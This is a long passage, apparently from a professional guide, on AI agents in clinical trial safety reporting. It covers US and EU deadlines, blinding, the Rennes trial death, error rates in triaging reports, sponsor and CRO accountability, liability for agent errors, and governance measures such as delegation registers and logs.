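US and EU rules set separate duties for different findings, so a company has to write its own definition of a major finding for an agent to follow. A workable definition would cover harm to participants, unexpected toxicity, threats to data integrity, and results that change the case for continuing the trial.

Reports of harm start with the investigator. In a US drug trial, the investigator must tell the sponsor about serious adverse events immediately, even if they seem unrelated to the drug, according to WCG, a company that runs ethics reviews. The EU allows 24 hours, and a protocol can exempt some events, such as deaths that the trial already counts as an outcome. The sponsor then decides whether the event is a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction (SUSAR), which it must report to regulators.

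US device trials follow different rules. The investigator has up to 10 working days to report an unanticipated adverse device effect to the sponsor and the review board. The sponsor must evaluate it immediately and send the results to FDA, the boards and the other investigators within 10 working days of first hearing about it, according to ECA Academy's *Safety Reporting*. If the sponsor finds that the device poses an unreasonable risk, it must end the affected studies within 5 working days of that finding and within 15 working days of first hearing about the effect (21 CFR 812.46).

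A toxicity result can require a report even if no participant has fallen ill. The US rule, 21 CFR 312.32, covers animal and laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, such as organ damage near the expected human dose. The findings needn't come from the sponsor's own work (eCFR, *IND safety reporting*). An agent that reads new papers for a discovery team could therefore come across a mouse study that the company has to report, although discovery work is mostly outside GxP. The agent needs a way to send such findings to the safety team, which may be in a different department.

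Under EU law, a breach of the trial rules or the protocol is serious if it is likely to significantly affect the reliability of the data. An investigator who invented blood pressure readings would cause a serious breach, and an agent that put the wrong units into 1,000 laboratory records might too. Under US drug rules, a sponsor that discovers an investigator's serious noncompliance must either correct it promptly or end the investigator's participation and tell FDA. The rules don't specify a number of days for this.

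The case for continuing a trial can change because the drug looks more dangerous than expected or because it doesn't work. Signs of greater danger usually require an urgent report. A lack of benefit often doesn't, although the international guideline ICH E2A calls for rapid communication if the drug was meant to treat a life-threatening disease. For other failures, the company should set its own reporting deadline, since participants are still exposed to the drug's risks.

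The table gives the main limits, in calendar days unless it says otherwise.

| Finding or action | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse event in a drug trial | Investigator tells sponsor immediately | Investigator tells sponsor within 24 hours, unless the protocol exempts the event |
| Fatal or life-threatening SUSAR | Sponsor tells FDA within 7 days of first receiving the information | Sponsor reports to the EudraVigilance database within 7 days of becoming aware |
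| Other SUSAR | Sponsor tells FDA and all participating investigators within 15 days of determining that it qualifies | Sponsor reports to EudraVigilance within 15 days of becoming aware |
| Serious device event | Investigator tells sponsor and review board within 10 working days; sponsor tells FDA, boards and investigators within 10 working days | Sponsor tells national authorities within 2 days if others face an imminent serious risk, otherwise 7 days (guidance) |
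| Toxicity result that suggests a significant human risk | Sponsor tells FDA and investigators within 15 days of determining that it qualifies | Sponsor tells the countries concerned within 15 days if it changes the balance of benefit and risk |
| Threat to data integrity | Sponsor acts promptly; tells FDA if it ends an investigator's participation | Sponsor reports a serious breach within 7 days of becoming aware |
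| Urgent safety measure | Act at once, then notify FDA and the review board | Act at once, then tell the countries concerned within 7 days |
| Stopping a drug trial for safety | Stop within 5 working days of deciding to; notify FDA, boards and investigators | Tell the countries concerned within 15 days of the halt |

The reporting requirements come from 21 CFR Parts 312 and 812, EU Regulation 536/2014 for drugs, and the EU Medical Device Regulation and its guidance. WCG's *IND Safety Reporting Webinar* (2026) notes that investigators must also report unanticipated problems to the review board within the time set by the board's own procedures. An agent that works across 40 hospitals may therefore face many local deadlines.

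An urgent safety measure is a change, such as skipping a dose, that protects participants from an immediate hazard. It doesn't need a regulator's prior permission, but an EU sponsor that halts a drug trial for safety reasons needs authorisation to restart it. An agent that can pause dosing therefore shouldn't be able to resume it.

### Who judges a reaction?

Different people judge whether a reaction was serious, whether the drug may have caused it, and whether it was expected. Together, these judgements determine whether the sponsor has to report the reaction within 7 or 15 days.

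Under the US rule, an event is serious if either the investigator or the sponsor thinks it resulted in death, immediate danger of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Some other important medical events also count. If the investigator calls an event serious, neither the sponsor nor its agent can overrule that judgment.

In the US, the sponsor judges causality. FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (a 2021 draft, replaced by a final version in December 2025) notes that ICH E2A instead recommends reporting if either the investigator or the sponsor suspects the drug. Under EU law, the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's opinion, and if the two disagree, the report must include both views.

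Suppose a participant spends two nights in hospital with severe liver injury. The hospital stay makes the event serious. One case can be enough to suspect the drug, because liver injury is uncommon and often caused by drugs, whereas one heart attack in a trial of 70-year-olds is very weak evidence. The reaction is unexpected if the investigator's brochure, which lists the known risks, mentions only raised liver enzymes, because a reaction that is more severe or more specific than the listed risk counts as unexpected.

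An agent could easily get expectedness wrong by searching the brochure for matching words. If the brochure mentions liver failure only as a problem with similar drugs, the agent might mark the reaction as expected. Under 21 CFR 312.32, the reaction is unexpected unless the brochure lists it for this particular drug. An agent can find the relevant passage and propose an answer, but a safety physician should make the judgement, and the sponsor is responsible for it.

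### Keeping unblinded results separate

In a blinded trial, participants and trial staff don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo or another treatment. This keeps hopes and fears from influencing the results, but it can also hide harm. Suppose 500 older people take a drug, 500 take a placebo, and 12 have heart attacks. If the sponsor expected about 10, the total looks ordinary even if 10 of the 12 were taking the drug. That split would be worrying, because chance alone would put at least 10 of the 12 in the drug group only about 2% of the time.

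Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee (DMC), a group of independent experts who see the unblinded results while the trial is running. The DMC can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. FDA's draft guidance suggested that the DMC could also advise the sponsor on whether a pattern of events needs a safety report, which would be a new role for most DMCs. The final guidance calls for the committee's charter to name this role, according to the CRO PROMETRIKA.

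The draft described two ways to look for such patterns. A sponsor can predict how often an event should occur and unblind the data for that event only if the total is much higher. This might miss the problem in the heart attack example, because 12 is close to 10. Alternatively, a separate team can compare the treatment groups at regular intervals, such as after each quarter of the target enrolment. FDA preferred regular comparisons when nobody can predict the rate accurately, but wanted the people who see the results completely separated from those who run the trial. It also warned against waiting for statistical significance when other evidence already suggests that the drug is the cause. RAPS reports that the final guidance revised the recommended approaches, so a sponsor shouldn't build its system from the draft alone.

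An agent with access to unblinded data could undo this separation without showing anyone a results table. If it also helps to run the trial, it might start requesting extra liver tests for certain participants or favouring hospitals where the drug seems to work. Staff could guess the results from this behaviour, or find them in the agent's saved memory, its logs or a summary for another agent. Replacing "drug" and "placebo" with "group A" and "group B" wouldn't be enough, because under FDA's draft, trial staff shouldn't see even coded group results on effectiveness.

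The sponsor should use a separate agent for unblinded data, with its own credentials and memory, and the DMC's independent statisticians should control it. The agent should have no tools that reach the live trial, and its results should go only to those statisticians. It could calculate the imbalance in heart attacks, but it doesn't fit FDA's draft description of the reviewing "entity" as an individual or group of individuals with the training and experience to make clinical judgements.

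This also limits what the agent may pause. If it stopped enrolment whenever the unblinded results looked bad, the pause would reveal to everyone that the drug group was doing worse. It should instead alert the chair of the DMC, who can call an urgent meeting. An agent that sees only blinded data can pause a dose without revealing how the groups compare.

### When the clock starts

The US rule counts the 7 days for reporting fatal and life-threatening reactions from the sponsor's "initial receipt of the information", but counts the 15 days for other reports from when the sponsor "determines" that the information qualifies. The December 2025 guidance repeats both starting points, according to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*, yet an FDA web page also starts the 15 days at initial receipt. A sponsor that counts the 15 days from receipt will meet the deadline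 on either reading.

Suppose a hospital emails the sponsor at 6 p.m. on Friday 6 March to report that a participant has died, perhaps because of the drug. An agent reads the email immediately and files the death as caused by the underlying disease. A safety physician first opens the email on Wednesday 11 March and suspects an unexpected reaction to the drug. The report is due by 13 March, two days later, because the sponsor received the information on Friday. The regulation doesn't mention software, but "receipt" doesn't depend on anyone reading the email.

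The word "determines" is harder to apply. A company would be unwise to rely on the argument that only a person can make the determination, and that the 15 days therefore don't start while a report sits in the agent's queue. The same regulation requires the sponsor to review safety information promptly, and leaving reports in a slow queue could breach that duty. If the agent has already labelled a report "serious, unexpected, probably drug-related", an inspector could also ask why the company hadn't yet made a determination.

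In EU trials, both deadlines run from when the sponsor becomes aware of the reaction. For marketed medicines, the EU's drug safety guide counts from when the minimum details reach "any personnel" of the company, including contractors. An agent isn't personnel, but under the guide's approach a company would have little excuse for letting its software hold a report before a person sees it. The safest policy is to count every deadline from when a report reaches any system that the sponsor or its contractor controls, and to show the deadline to a named person at once. The log should record when the report arrived, when the agent read it and when a person did.

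### Trials that report in real time

FDA is also testing whether it can receive safety signals during a trial, without waiting for the sponsor to collect and submit the data. In April 2026, it announced two proof-of-concept trials. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a Phase 2 trial in patients with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a Phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer.

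FDA agreed with each sponsor on which signals to report. An automated platform from Paradigm Health sends them to the agency, according to Clinical Trials Arena. By the time of the announcement, FDA had received and validated signals from TRAVERSE, while Amgen was still choosing its final sites. This shows that the technical connection works, but not that FDA caught a danger sooner or that any trial participant was safer. The announcement doesn't describe the platform as an AI agent. FDA planned a wider pilot and expected to choose its participants in August, according to RAPS.

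In an ordinary trial, a safety physician can correct a wrong label before the report leaves the company. With real-time reporting, an agent that chose which signals to send directly to FDA might send a false alarm within minutes, or miss a real signal and leave the agency to assume there was no problem. A sponsor would need to test whether the system misses signals it should send, as well as whether its messages arrive.

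### What happened in Rennes

A Phase 1 trial in Rennes, France, shows that people can meet a reporting deadline and still act too late. In January 2016, the CRO Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial, in healthy volunteers. France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, later investigated how the companies ran the trial, and an expert committee set up by the French drug regulator, ANSM, examined the drug.

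On 6 January, six men began taking 50 mg a day, the highest repeated dose in the trial so far. On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, one of them fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man's condition worsened greatly that day, and the companies then stopped dosing. He died on 17 January. Four of the other five developed neurological symptoms.

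Biotrial knew that a volunteer was in hospital when it gave the sixth dose, but IGAS found that Biotrial hadn't done enough to find out how he was. The companies also hadn't told the other volunteers, who might have refused the dose if they had known. Nobody had yet concluded that the drug had made him ill, so dosing went on as planned. Biotrial rejected the criticism and said it had followed the rules.

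The companies told ANSM on 14 January, four days after the man went to hospital. That was within the 7-day limit for a life-threatening SUSAR, but IGAS found it too late because French law separately required them to report without delay a new safety problem and the urgent measures they had taken. An agent that treated day 7 as the target would also have reported too late.

The case suggests that in an early trial, an unexplained hospital admission should block the next dose until a doctor has spoken to the hospital and decided what to do. Ordinary software could enforce that, and an agent might help by detecting the admission. But an agent with access only to the trial's own database would have lacked the hospital's information, and someone still had to decide what to do.

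We also can't be sure that skipping the sixth dose would have spared the other four men. ANSM's committee focused on the drug and the doses, which far exceeded the amount needed to block the enzyme it targeted. Faster escalation on 10 January couldn't have corrected the earlier choice of doses.

### Sorting 10,000 reports

Suppose a company has 10,000 unread trial reports, 100 of which describe major findings. An agent sorts them with 98% sensitivity, meaning it flags 98 of the 100, and 90% specificity, meaning it leaves 90% of the other 9,900 unflagged.

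| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major finding | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| No major finding | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,088 | 8,912 | 10,000 |

Only 98 of the 1,088 alerts (9%) are real, even though the agent's sensitivity and specificity both look high. A stricter setting might raise specificity to 99% and reduce false alarms from 990 to 99. But if that lowered sensitivity to 90%, the agent would miss 10 major findings instead of 2.

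These figures can be used to test the rule that an agent may raise a report's priority or pause an activity but may never downgrade or close a report. If the agent could close everything it didn't flag, two major findings would be among the 8,912 reports it closed. A random check of 500 of those reports would have only about an 11% chance of finding at least one of them.

The agent might also miss more than two. If the company had measured its sensitivity on only 100 known major findings, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 93%.

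The rule keeps the missed reports in the queue, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads them in time. If the safety team can read 500 reports a day, it needs 20 working days for all 10,000. If it reads the agent's alerts first, it will reach 98 of the major findings in just over two days. The other two could wait another three and a half weeks, and if either is a fatal reaction, the company would then miss the 7-day deadline. To prevent this, the company would need more readers or a different kind of check on the unflagged reports. For example, ordinary software could bring forward every report that mentions a death, intensive care or a hospital stay, even if the agent didn't flag it.

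Reviewers may also miss more findings than the agent does. If they wrongly dismiss 5% of the 98 real alerts, they miss about five major findings, more than twice as many as the agent missed. An error rate that high is quite possible when ten out of eleven alerts are false. Reviewers should have to give a reason for dismissing an alert, and a second person should check dismissals that involve a death or a possible threat to life.

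The rule is stricter than the main international advice on AI in drug safety, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). This non-binding report comes from CIOMS, an organisation that brings together regulators, companies and academics. The report would allow a process to run without a person taking part in it or overseeing it if a risk assessment supports this and the company has reduced the risks. It would also let a company check a large share of the output at first and less as confidence grows.

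That flexibility makes sense for work such as finding duplicate reports, where CIOMS expects a missed duplicate to do little or no harm. But if the agent wrongly matches two reports and deletes one, it could hide a real case, so the agent should link the reports and leave both open. CIOMS gives clinical trial cases as an example of a high-risk context. It also warns that people miss very rare errors more often than common ones, which applies to the two missed findings in 8,912 reports.

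If a tool for detecting serious cases starts to miss some, CIOMS suggests that people might review every case it classed as non-serious until they understand the problem. In the example, that would mean reading 8,912 reports at short notice, which is possible only if the agent hasn't deleted them. The review could still help participants, but it would be too late to meet deadlines that had already passed. CIOMS also warns of cascading failures between agents, so the agent that sorts reports should read the original text instead of another agent's summary.

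An agent's authority to pause dosing needs tighter limits than its authority to raise an alert. If the agent paused dosing every time it flagged a report, it would pause 990 times for no good reason. In a Phase 1 trial with healthy volunteers, a missed dose usually only delays the trial, so an agent could block the next dose after any unexplained hospital admission, and only a doctor could lift the block. In a cancer trial, missing treatment may harm the patient, so the agent should call the doctor at once and leave the dosing schedule unchanged.

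## Who is accountable when an agent coordinates in-house teams and contractors?

Companies and people are responsible for what an AI agent does, because the agent can't hold a legal duty. When a sponsor's agent sends instructions to a contractor's agent, the sponsor usually remains responsible for the trial. The contractor is responsible for the work it agreed to take on, and the investigator for the participants' treatment. After a mistake, it is much harder to establish who should have caught it and who pays for it.

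### How trial duties move between firms

Under 21 CFR 312.52 in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), a US drug sponsor may transfer any or all of its trial obligations to a CRO, but only in writing. If the sponsor transfers only some of them, the document must describe each one, and the sponsor keeps any that are not described. The CRO must follow the rules for the obligations it accepts, and FDA can take the same action against it as against a sponsor. The sponsor must also list the transferred obligations in its application to start trials, according to FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

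Suppose a contract gives a CRO "site monitoring and visit scheduling", but nobody has written down who checks blood results before the next dose. If that check is one of the sponsor's duties, the sponsor remains responsible for it, even if all its staff believe the CRO is doing it.

The US drug rule, 21 CFR 312.52, lets a sponsor transfer responsibility itself to a contract research organization (CRO). ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)*, by contrast, leaves "ultimate responsibility" with the sponsor whatever the sponsor transfers. Article 71 of EU Regulation 536/2014 is similar, and it is legally binding. Even in the US, sponsors can't avoid potential liability by delegating, according to the lawyer Elaine Tseng in FDAnews' *Sponsors’ Delegation Won’t Transfer Liability to CROs*. The US rules for device trials, 21 CFR Part 812, have no equivalent of 312.52, so a device sponsor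 that hires a CRO keeps all its obligations.

Under the guideline, whose current text ICH adopted in June 2026, a sponsor should check that a service provider is suitable, have access to information such as the provider's procedures and performance figures, and oversee important work that the provider subcontracts. If a CRO's scheduling agent runs on a language model rented from another firm, the sponsor may therefore need to know how the CRO controls that firm's service, even though the sponsor has no contract with the firm.

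### Quality agreements in manufacturing

FDA regards a contract manufacturer or testing laboratory as an extension of the drug company's own facility (eCFR, *Contract facilities (including consulting laboratories) utilized as extramural facilities by pharmaceutical manufacturers*). By statute, good manufacturing practice has also included oversight of manufacturing since 2012 (Katz, 2014).

The product's owner and its contractor usually divide the work in a quality agreement. FDA's *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016) explains how to use these agreements. FDA recommends them for drugs, but US law doesn't require them, according to the law firm AGG in *You Can't Pass the Regulatory Compliance Buck with a Quality Agreement* (2017). Device makers, however, must have written quality agreements for outsourced processes that affect whether the device meets its requirements, because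 US device rules now incorporate ISO 13485, which requires them.

A quality agreement can assign tasks to a product's owner and its contractor, but both firms remain bound by the law. The owner's quality unit still has to approve or reject what the contractor makes, as the law firm Duane Morris points out. In one of FDA's scenarios, a contractor's batch records leave out the addition of reclaimed powder, and the contractor replies that the records meet the terms of its quality agreement. FDA says both firms appear to be in violation, according to BioPharma Dive's *FDA finalizes quality guidelines for contract manufacturers*.

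Private Label Skin Care, a California company, kept distributing batches of a product after its contract manufacturer reported that they contained elevated impurities. It recalled them only after FDA raised the matter in a call. In the warning letter *Private Label Skin Care, Inc* (2025), FDA told the company that it was "responsible for the quality of your drugs regardless of agreements in place".

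The same reasoning should apply if the owner's agent tells the contractor's agent to skip an impurity test. Neither company could excuse itself by showing that the other had given or accepted the instruction. RAPS reports that FDA limited its guidance on quality agreements to commercial manufacturing, but said the principles may also be useful in areas such as clinical research.

### Can an agent or its vendor take over a duty?

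An agent can't take over a sponsor's duty under US drug rules. The rules define a contract research organization (CRO) as "a person" that assumes a sponsor's obligations as an independent contractor, and US drug law defines a person as an individual, partnership, corporation or association.

The company that sells the agent is a person in this sense, so it could accept a transferred duty. But a software subscription doesn't describe any sponsor obligations, so it doesn't transfer any. A vendor also has little reason to agree to a transfer, because FDA could then treat it like a sponsor. The vendor may still be a service provider under the ICH guideline, which defines that term as any person or organisation whose service a sponsor or investigator uses to carry out trial-related activities. The sponsor would then have to assess and oversee the vendor but couldn't pass any responsibility to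 it.

Agents might also accidentally appear to transfer a duty. Suppose a sponsor's agent writes, "From now on, please confirm liver safety before each dose," and the CRO's agent replies, "Confirmed." The exchange is in writing, and 312.52 doesn't require a signature. Under the US E-SIGN Act, a contract can be valid even if software formed it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the company. The sponsor could argue that the duty had passed to the CRO, and the CRO could argue that nobody had authorised its agent to accept it. The firms can avoid this dispute by stating in their contract that only named people may change who holds a duty.

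### A liver result passed between two agents

Suppose a US sponsor tests a drug, given as a weekly infusion, in the US and Sweden. The trial protocol requires hospitals to withhold the drug if a patient's level of ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, exceeds five times the upper limit of normal. The upper limit of normal is 40 units per litre, so the threshold is 200. The Swedish laboratory reports ALT in microkatals per litre, and one microkatal equals 60 units.

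On Monday, the laboratory reports an ALT of 5.0 microkatals per litre for one participant, which equals 300 units per litre, or 7.5 times the upper limit of normal. The sponsor's safety agent drops the laboratory's unit, reads the result as 5 units per litre and marks it as acceptable.

On Tuesday, the agent sends the CRO's scheduling agent the message "Liver results acceptable, continue dosing." The scheduling agent books an infusion for Wednesday and notifies the hospital. The investigator can access the laboratory report through an online portal but doesn't open it, and the participant receives the infusion. On Thursday, the sponsor's in-house toxicologist reads a summary stating that no participant has exceeded the liver threshold, and by Saturday the participant has liver failure.

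| Step | Who owed what | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reports 5.0 | Laboratory: a correct result with its unit. Sponsor: a tested data transfer | Original laboratory file; test results for the transfer |
| Sponsor's agent accepts the result | Sponsor: review of safety evidence and validation of the agent | Value and unit the agent used; validation tests; name of the person who manages the agent |
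| Agent tells the CRO's agent to continue | Sponsor: control over the instructions its agent can send | The message, with the sending account, time and permission |
| CRO's agent books the infusion | CRO: the duties in the written transfer | Transfer document; log of checks before the booking |
| Hospital gives the infusion | Investigator: timely review of laboratory results and the medical decision to dose | Portal access log; participant's medical notes |
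| Toxicologist reads the summary | Sponsor: a qualified safety reviewer with enough information. Toxicologist: the review their role requires | The summary; role description; list of sources the toxicologist could open |

The sponsor has the weakest position because it was required to review the safety evidence, and it let an agent send dosing instructions without having tested it with Swedish units. A basic range check would probably have exposed the problem, since most of the same laboratory's earlier results would have been below 1, which is implausible for ALT in units per litre.

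The CRO's accountability depends on which duties the transfer document assigned to it. If the CRO had agreed only to schedule visits, it could argue that it did so correctly. If it had accepted responsibility for monitoring participants' safety, it should have checked the laboratory result, and relying on the sponsor's message would be a poor defence.

The investigator can't treat the booking as medical clearance. Under the guideline, investigators should promptly review laboratory data that affect treatment or safety, including results from outside laboratories. But the sponsor should make sure investigators have timely access to those data. If the sponsor's system had hidden the result until the agent finished processing it, much of the blame would shift from the investigator to the sponsor.

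It would be hard to blame the toxicologist, who received the summary after the infusion and had no reason to suspect a unit error. The sponsor must name the person responsible for reviewing trial safety information, and that person is more likely to be a safety physician, because toxicologists tend to specialise in laboratory and animal findings. The physician may have assumed that the toxicologist was checking liver results, while the toxicologist assumed that the physician had already checked the data behind the summary.

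The same thing could happen between the firms. The sponsor may have expected the CRO to check results before booking, the CRO may have treated the sponsor's message as clearance, and the hospital may have treated the booking as clearance. The law can assign each of them a duty after the injury, but that would be too late to stop Wednesday's infusion.

### When executives answer personally

US executives can be criminally liable for a violation they didn't know about. The rule comes from *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain after inspectors found rodents in a company warehouse. He said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. The court held that an executive can be guilty if their position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and they failed to do so.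 An executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defence.

A first offence of this kind is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove intent. They used the doctrine against four executives of the device maker Synthes, who pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers after the company promoted a bone cement for an unapproved use in spinal surgery and tested it on patients without FDA's permission. Three patients died during operations, and the executives received prison sentences of five to nine months.

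Misreading one liver result isn't clearly a crime under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. But failing to make a required trial safety report is a prohibited act, so executives would face more risk if the unit error led the sponsor to miss a report. An executive who had approved the agent's power to send dosing instructions would struggle to claim they had been powerless. The toxicologist would face much less risk because they had no authority over the agent.

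Prosecutors rarely bring such cases, and a May 2025 executive order discourages criminal enforcement of regulatory offences that don't require intent. But the doctrine still gives senior managers a good reason to find out which agents in their department can send instructions to other firms.

### Claims by injured participants

US drug law doesn't give an injured participant a right to sue for a breach of its rules. They would usually have to bring a negligence claim under state law and show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the injury. The investigator's duty to a participant is relatively clear. Courts have been less consistent about the duties of a sponsor that never meets the participant, although breaking FDA rules may be evidence that the sponsor was careless.

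Causation could be difficult to prove in the liver case. The participant's ALT was already 7.5 times the upper limit of normal on Monday, so earlier infusions may have caused part of the injury. A negligence claim over the misread result would cover only the harm that withholding Wednesday's infusion would have prevented.

No general US federal law requires sponsors to compensate participants who are injured without anyone being at fault, but EU countries must have compensation systems for trial injuries, such as insurance. Under the ICH guideline, a consent form shouldn't contain anything that appears to release the sponsor or its service providers from liability for negligence.

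### The EU Product Liability Directive

The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives injured people another route to compensation. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on a supplier's servers. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

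In the liver case, the participant could bring a claim in Sweden against the company that made the agent. If the sponsor built the agent for its own use, the sponsor may count as the manufacturer. The company that supplied the language model could also be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The supplier might reply that the model was safe for its intended uses and that the sponsor had failed to provide the unit. A court would have to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the model, as well as what the supplier had promised.

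The investigator's failure to open the report wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured participant, although the manufacturer might recover some of the money from others. The manufacturer also can't limit that liability by contract.

The court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A company that hasn't kept its agent's logs could therefore lose a case it might have won. The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

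The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to private property and data. It doesn't compensate a sponsor for a delayed trial or a failed drug programme. An agent in service before 9 December 2026 generally falls under the older rules, which didn't clearly cover software, but a substantial later modification may bring it under the new ones.

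### What vendor contracts do with the loss

Contracts can determine which company finally pays, even when they can't change what a company owes a regulator or an injured person. Under standard business terms for language models, the vendor typically doesn't promise accurate output, and the customer is responsible for checking it. The terms commonly exclude liability for indirect losses and limit the vendor's total liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Vendors' promises to cover third-party claims often concern copyright, not physical injury.

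Suppose the sponsor pays the participant $5 million and has paid the vendor $300,000 in the past year. If the vendor's liability were capped at 12 months' fees, the sponsor would bear $4.7 million of the loss even if the vendor were entirely at fault. The vendor would also have much less financial reason than the sponsor to prevent the error.

Sponsors and CROs usually negotiate their contracts individually, but the sponsor often agrees to cover claims that arise from the drug or from following the protocol, and the CRO covers those that arise from its own negligence. The liver case fits both, because the CRO followed the sponsor's instruction but may have been careless in not checking the result. The contract should therefore specify whether an agent's message counts as the sponsor's instruction, and who pays if the message is wrong.

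A sponsor may be able to negotiate a higher cap on the vendor's liability for personal injury, or a promise from the vendor to help investigate accidents. If it can't, it needs to check that its own trial insurance covers errors by software. Insurance pays for the loss but doesn't help the sponsor find out what went wrong.

### Does existing law leave a gap?

People who think existing law is sufficient can point out that a company always answers for the tools it chooses. This argument works well for regulatory duties, because FDA could find that the sponsor had failed to review safety evidence without deciding whether anyone could have predicted the agent's mistake. In the liver case, at least one company is clearly responsible, and probably two are.

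Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that legal responsibility for an agent or machine depends on what someone could foresee and which precautions they took. If nobody could have foreseen or controlled what an agent did, an injured person may struggle to show that anyone was negligent.

The liver case is a poor example of such a gap, since anyone who knew that the Swedish laboratory used different units could have foreseen the mistake. The argument would be stronger if the agent had converted 10,000 results correctly and then failed after the vendor changed the model overnight. Even then, the sponsor could have foreseen that a new model might behave differently, and it didn't need to predict the exact error to prevent the agent from clearing doses.

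The gap is more serious for individuals. A named safety physician may take the blame for an error they had no real chance to stop, like the quality manager with 300 documents to approve in a day.

Reed and colleagues argue that regulation should recognise the vendor's part in the risk while keeping the regulated company primarily responsible. They think each firm's share should reflect what it contributed to the risk, what it knew and what it could have prevented. This argument is strongest when knowledge is split between companies. The vendor might know from its own tests that the model sometimes drops units, while only the sponsor knows that a laboratory in the trial uses microkatals. The vendor should bear part of the loss if it kept its test results secret, but the sponsor should bear nearly all of it if it ignored a warning the vendor had published.

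Their paper examines UK and EU rules on online content, data protection, financial services and AI, but not on medicines. Microsoft funded the research and, as a major AI supplier, has an interest in the outcome, although the proposal would increase suppliers' responsibilities.

Drug regulators could require AI vendors to disclose known failures and announce model changes, which would not weaken the sponsor's duty. Sponsors can already ask for both in their contracts. Making the vendor solely responsible would be much harder to justify, because only the sponsor and its contractors know the protocol, the participants and the other safeguards.

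### One owner and a written register

Each agent should have one named owner, with enough time and authority to restrict it or switch it off. The ICH guideline already calls for sponsors to record their important computerised systems, including what each one does, how it connects to others and who manages it. For the liver agent, the owner could be the safety physician who reviews the trial's results. A software manager could maintain the agent but wouldn't know when a liver result was dangerous.

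A delegation register lists what each agent may do and who remains responsible. Investigators already keep a similar record of the people to whom they have delegated trial tasks. The entry for the sponsor's agent might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Named safety physician, with a deputy |
| Task | Compare liver results with the protocol's limits |
| Permitted actions | Flag a result; ask the CRO to hold a booking |
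| Prohibited actions | Clear a dose; change who holds a duty |
| May contact | Safety physician, investigator, CRO's scheduling agent |
| Who holds the duties | Sponsor for safety review; investigator for the dosing decision |
| Valid for | Protocol version 3, the tested model version and the listed laboratories |

Under this entry, the sponsor's agent couldn't have sent the instruction to continue if ordinary software had enforced the list. The entry would also have required a new test before the agent could read a new laboratory's results. The CRO needs a matching entry for its own agent. If the sponsor's register assigns the checking of results to the CRO and the CRO's register assigns it to the sponsor, the firms can find the conflict before the trial starts.

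### Separate accounts and connected logs

Each firm's agents should have their own accounts and only the permissions they need. If both agents shared a "trial administrator" account, the booking log couldn't show which company had scheduled the infusion. Shared access would also increase each agent's effective autonomy, since a fault in the sponsor's agent could cause it to change the CRO's bookings directly.

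The logs should let an investigator trace an instruction from the infusion back to the laboratory file. One way is to give every laboratory result a reference number and include it in each message and booking based on that result. The sponsor's message would contain that number, the value, the unit, the protocol version and the permission the agent used. Under the guideline, systems should record workflow actions as well as changes to data, with unambiguous timestamps. The timestamps matter when a laboratory in Sweden and a sponsor in California must agree whether a result arrived before a dose.

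Before the trial starts, the firms could test the connection between their agents by sending an invented result of 5.0 microkatals per litre through the whole chain and checking that it blocks the booking and reaches a doctor.

### The right to refuse and the right to audit

A contractor should be able to question or refuse an agent's instruction without breaching its contract. The CRO's system could hold a booking if the sponsor's message lacks a laboratory value and unit. The query should then go to a named person at the sponsor rather than to the sponsor's agent, which might repeat its mistake. If interrupting the drug would be dangerous, the investigator should hear about the hold immediately and decide whether to give the dose.

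The right to ask questions isn't always enough. Private Label's contractor warned the company about the impurities, but the company kept distributing the product. A contractor also needs the right to stop its own work and a way to reach someone at the other firm who isn't responsible for the deadline. The contract can protect the contractor from penalties for a delay if it had a reasonable safety concern.

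Sponsors should also be able to audit the agents that contractors use. Under the guideline, agreements should allow sponsors to audit service providers and regulators to inspect them, with direct access to source records. A CRO can't fully meet these terms if its software vendor refuses to provide the agent's records, so it needs similar rights in its contract with the vendor. A large vendor may offer only an outside auditor's general security report, which wouldn't show why the agent booked a particular infusion.

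The vendor may also delete the agent's inputs and outputs after a month. According to eCFR, US drug sponsors must keep required trial records for two years after the drug is approved. If it isn't approved, the two years start once the investigational use has ended and FDA has been notified. EU law generally requires sponsors to keep the main trial file for at least 25 years. The sponsor and CRO therefore need to copy the relevant logs to their own archives from the first day of the trial.
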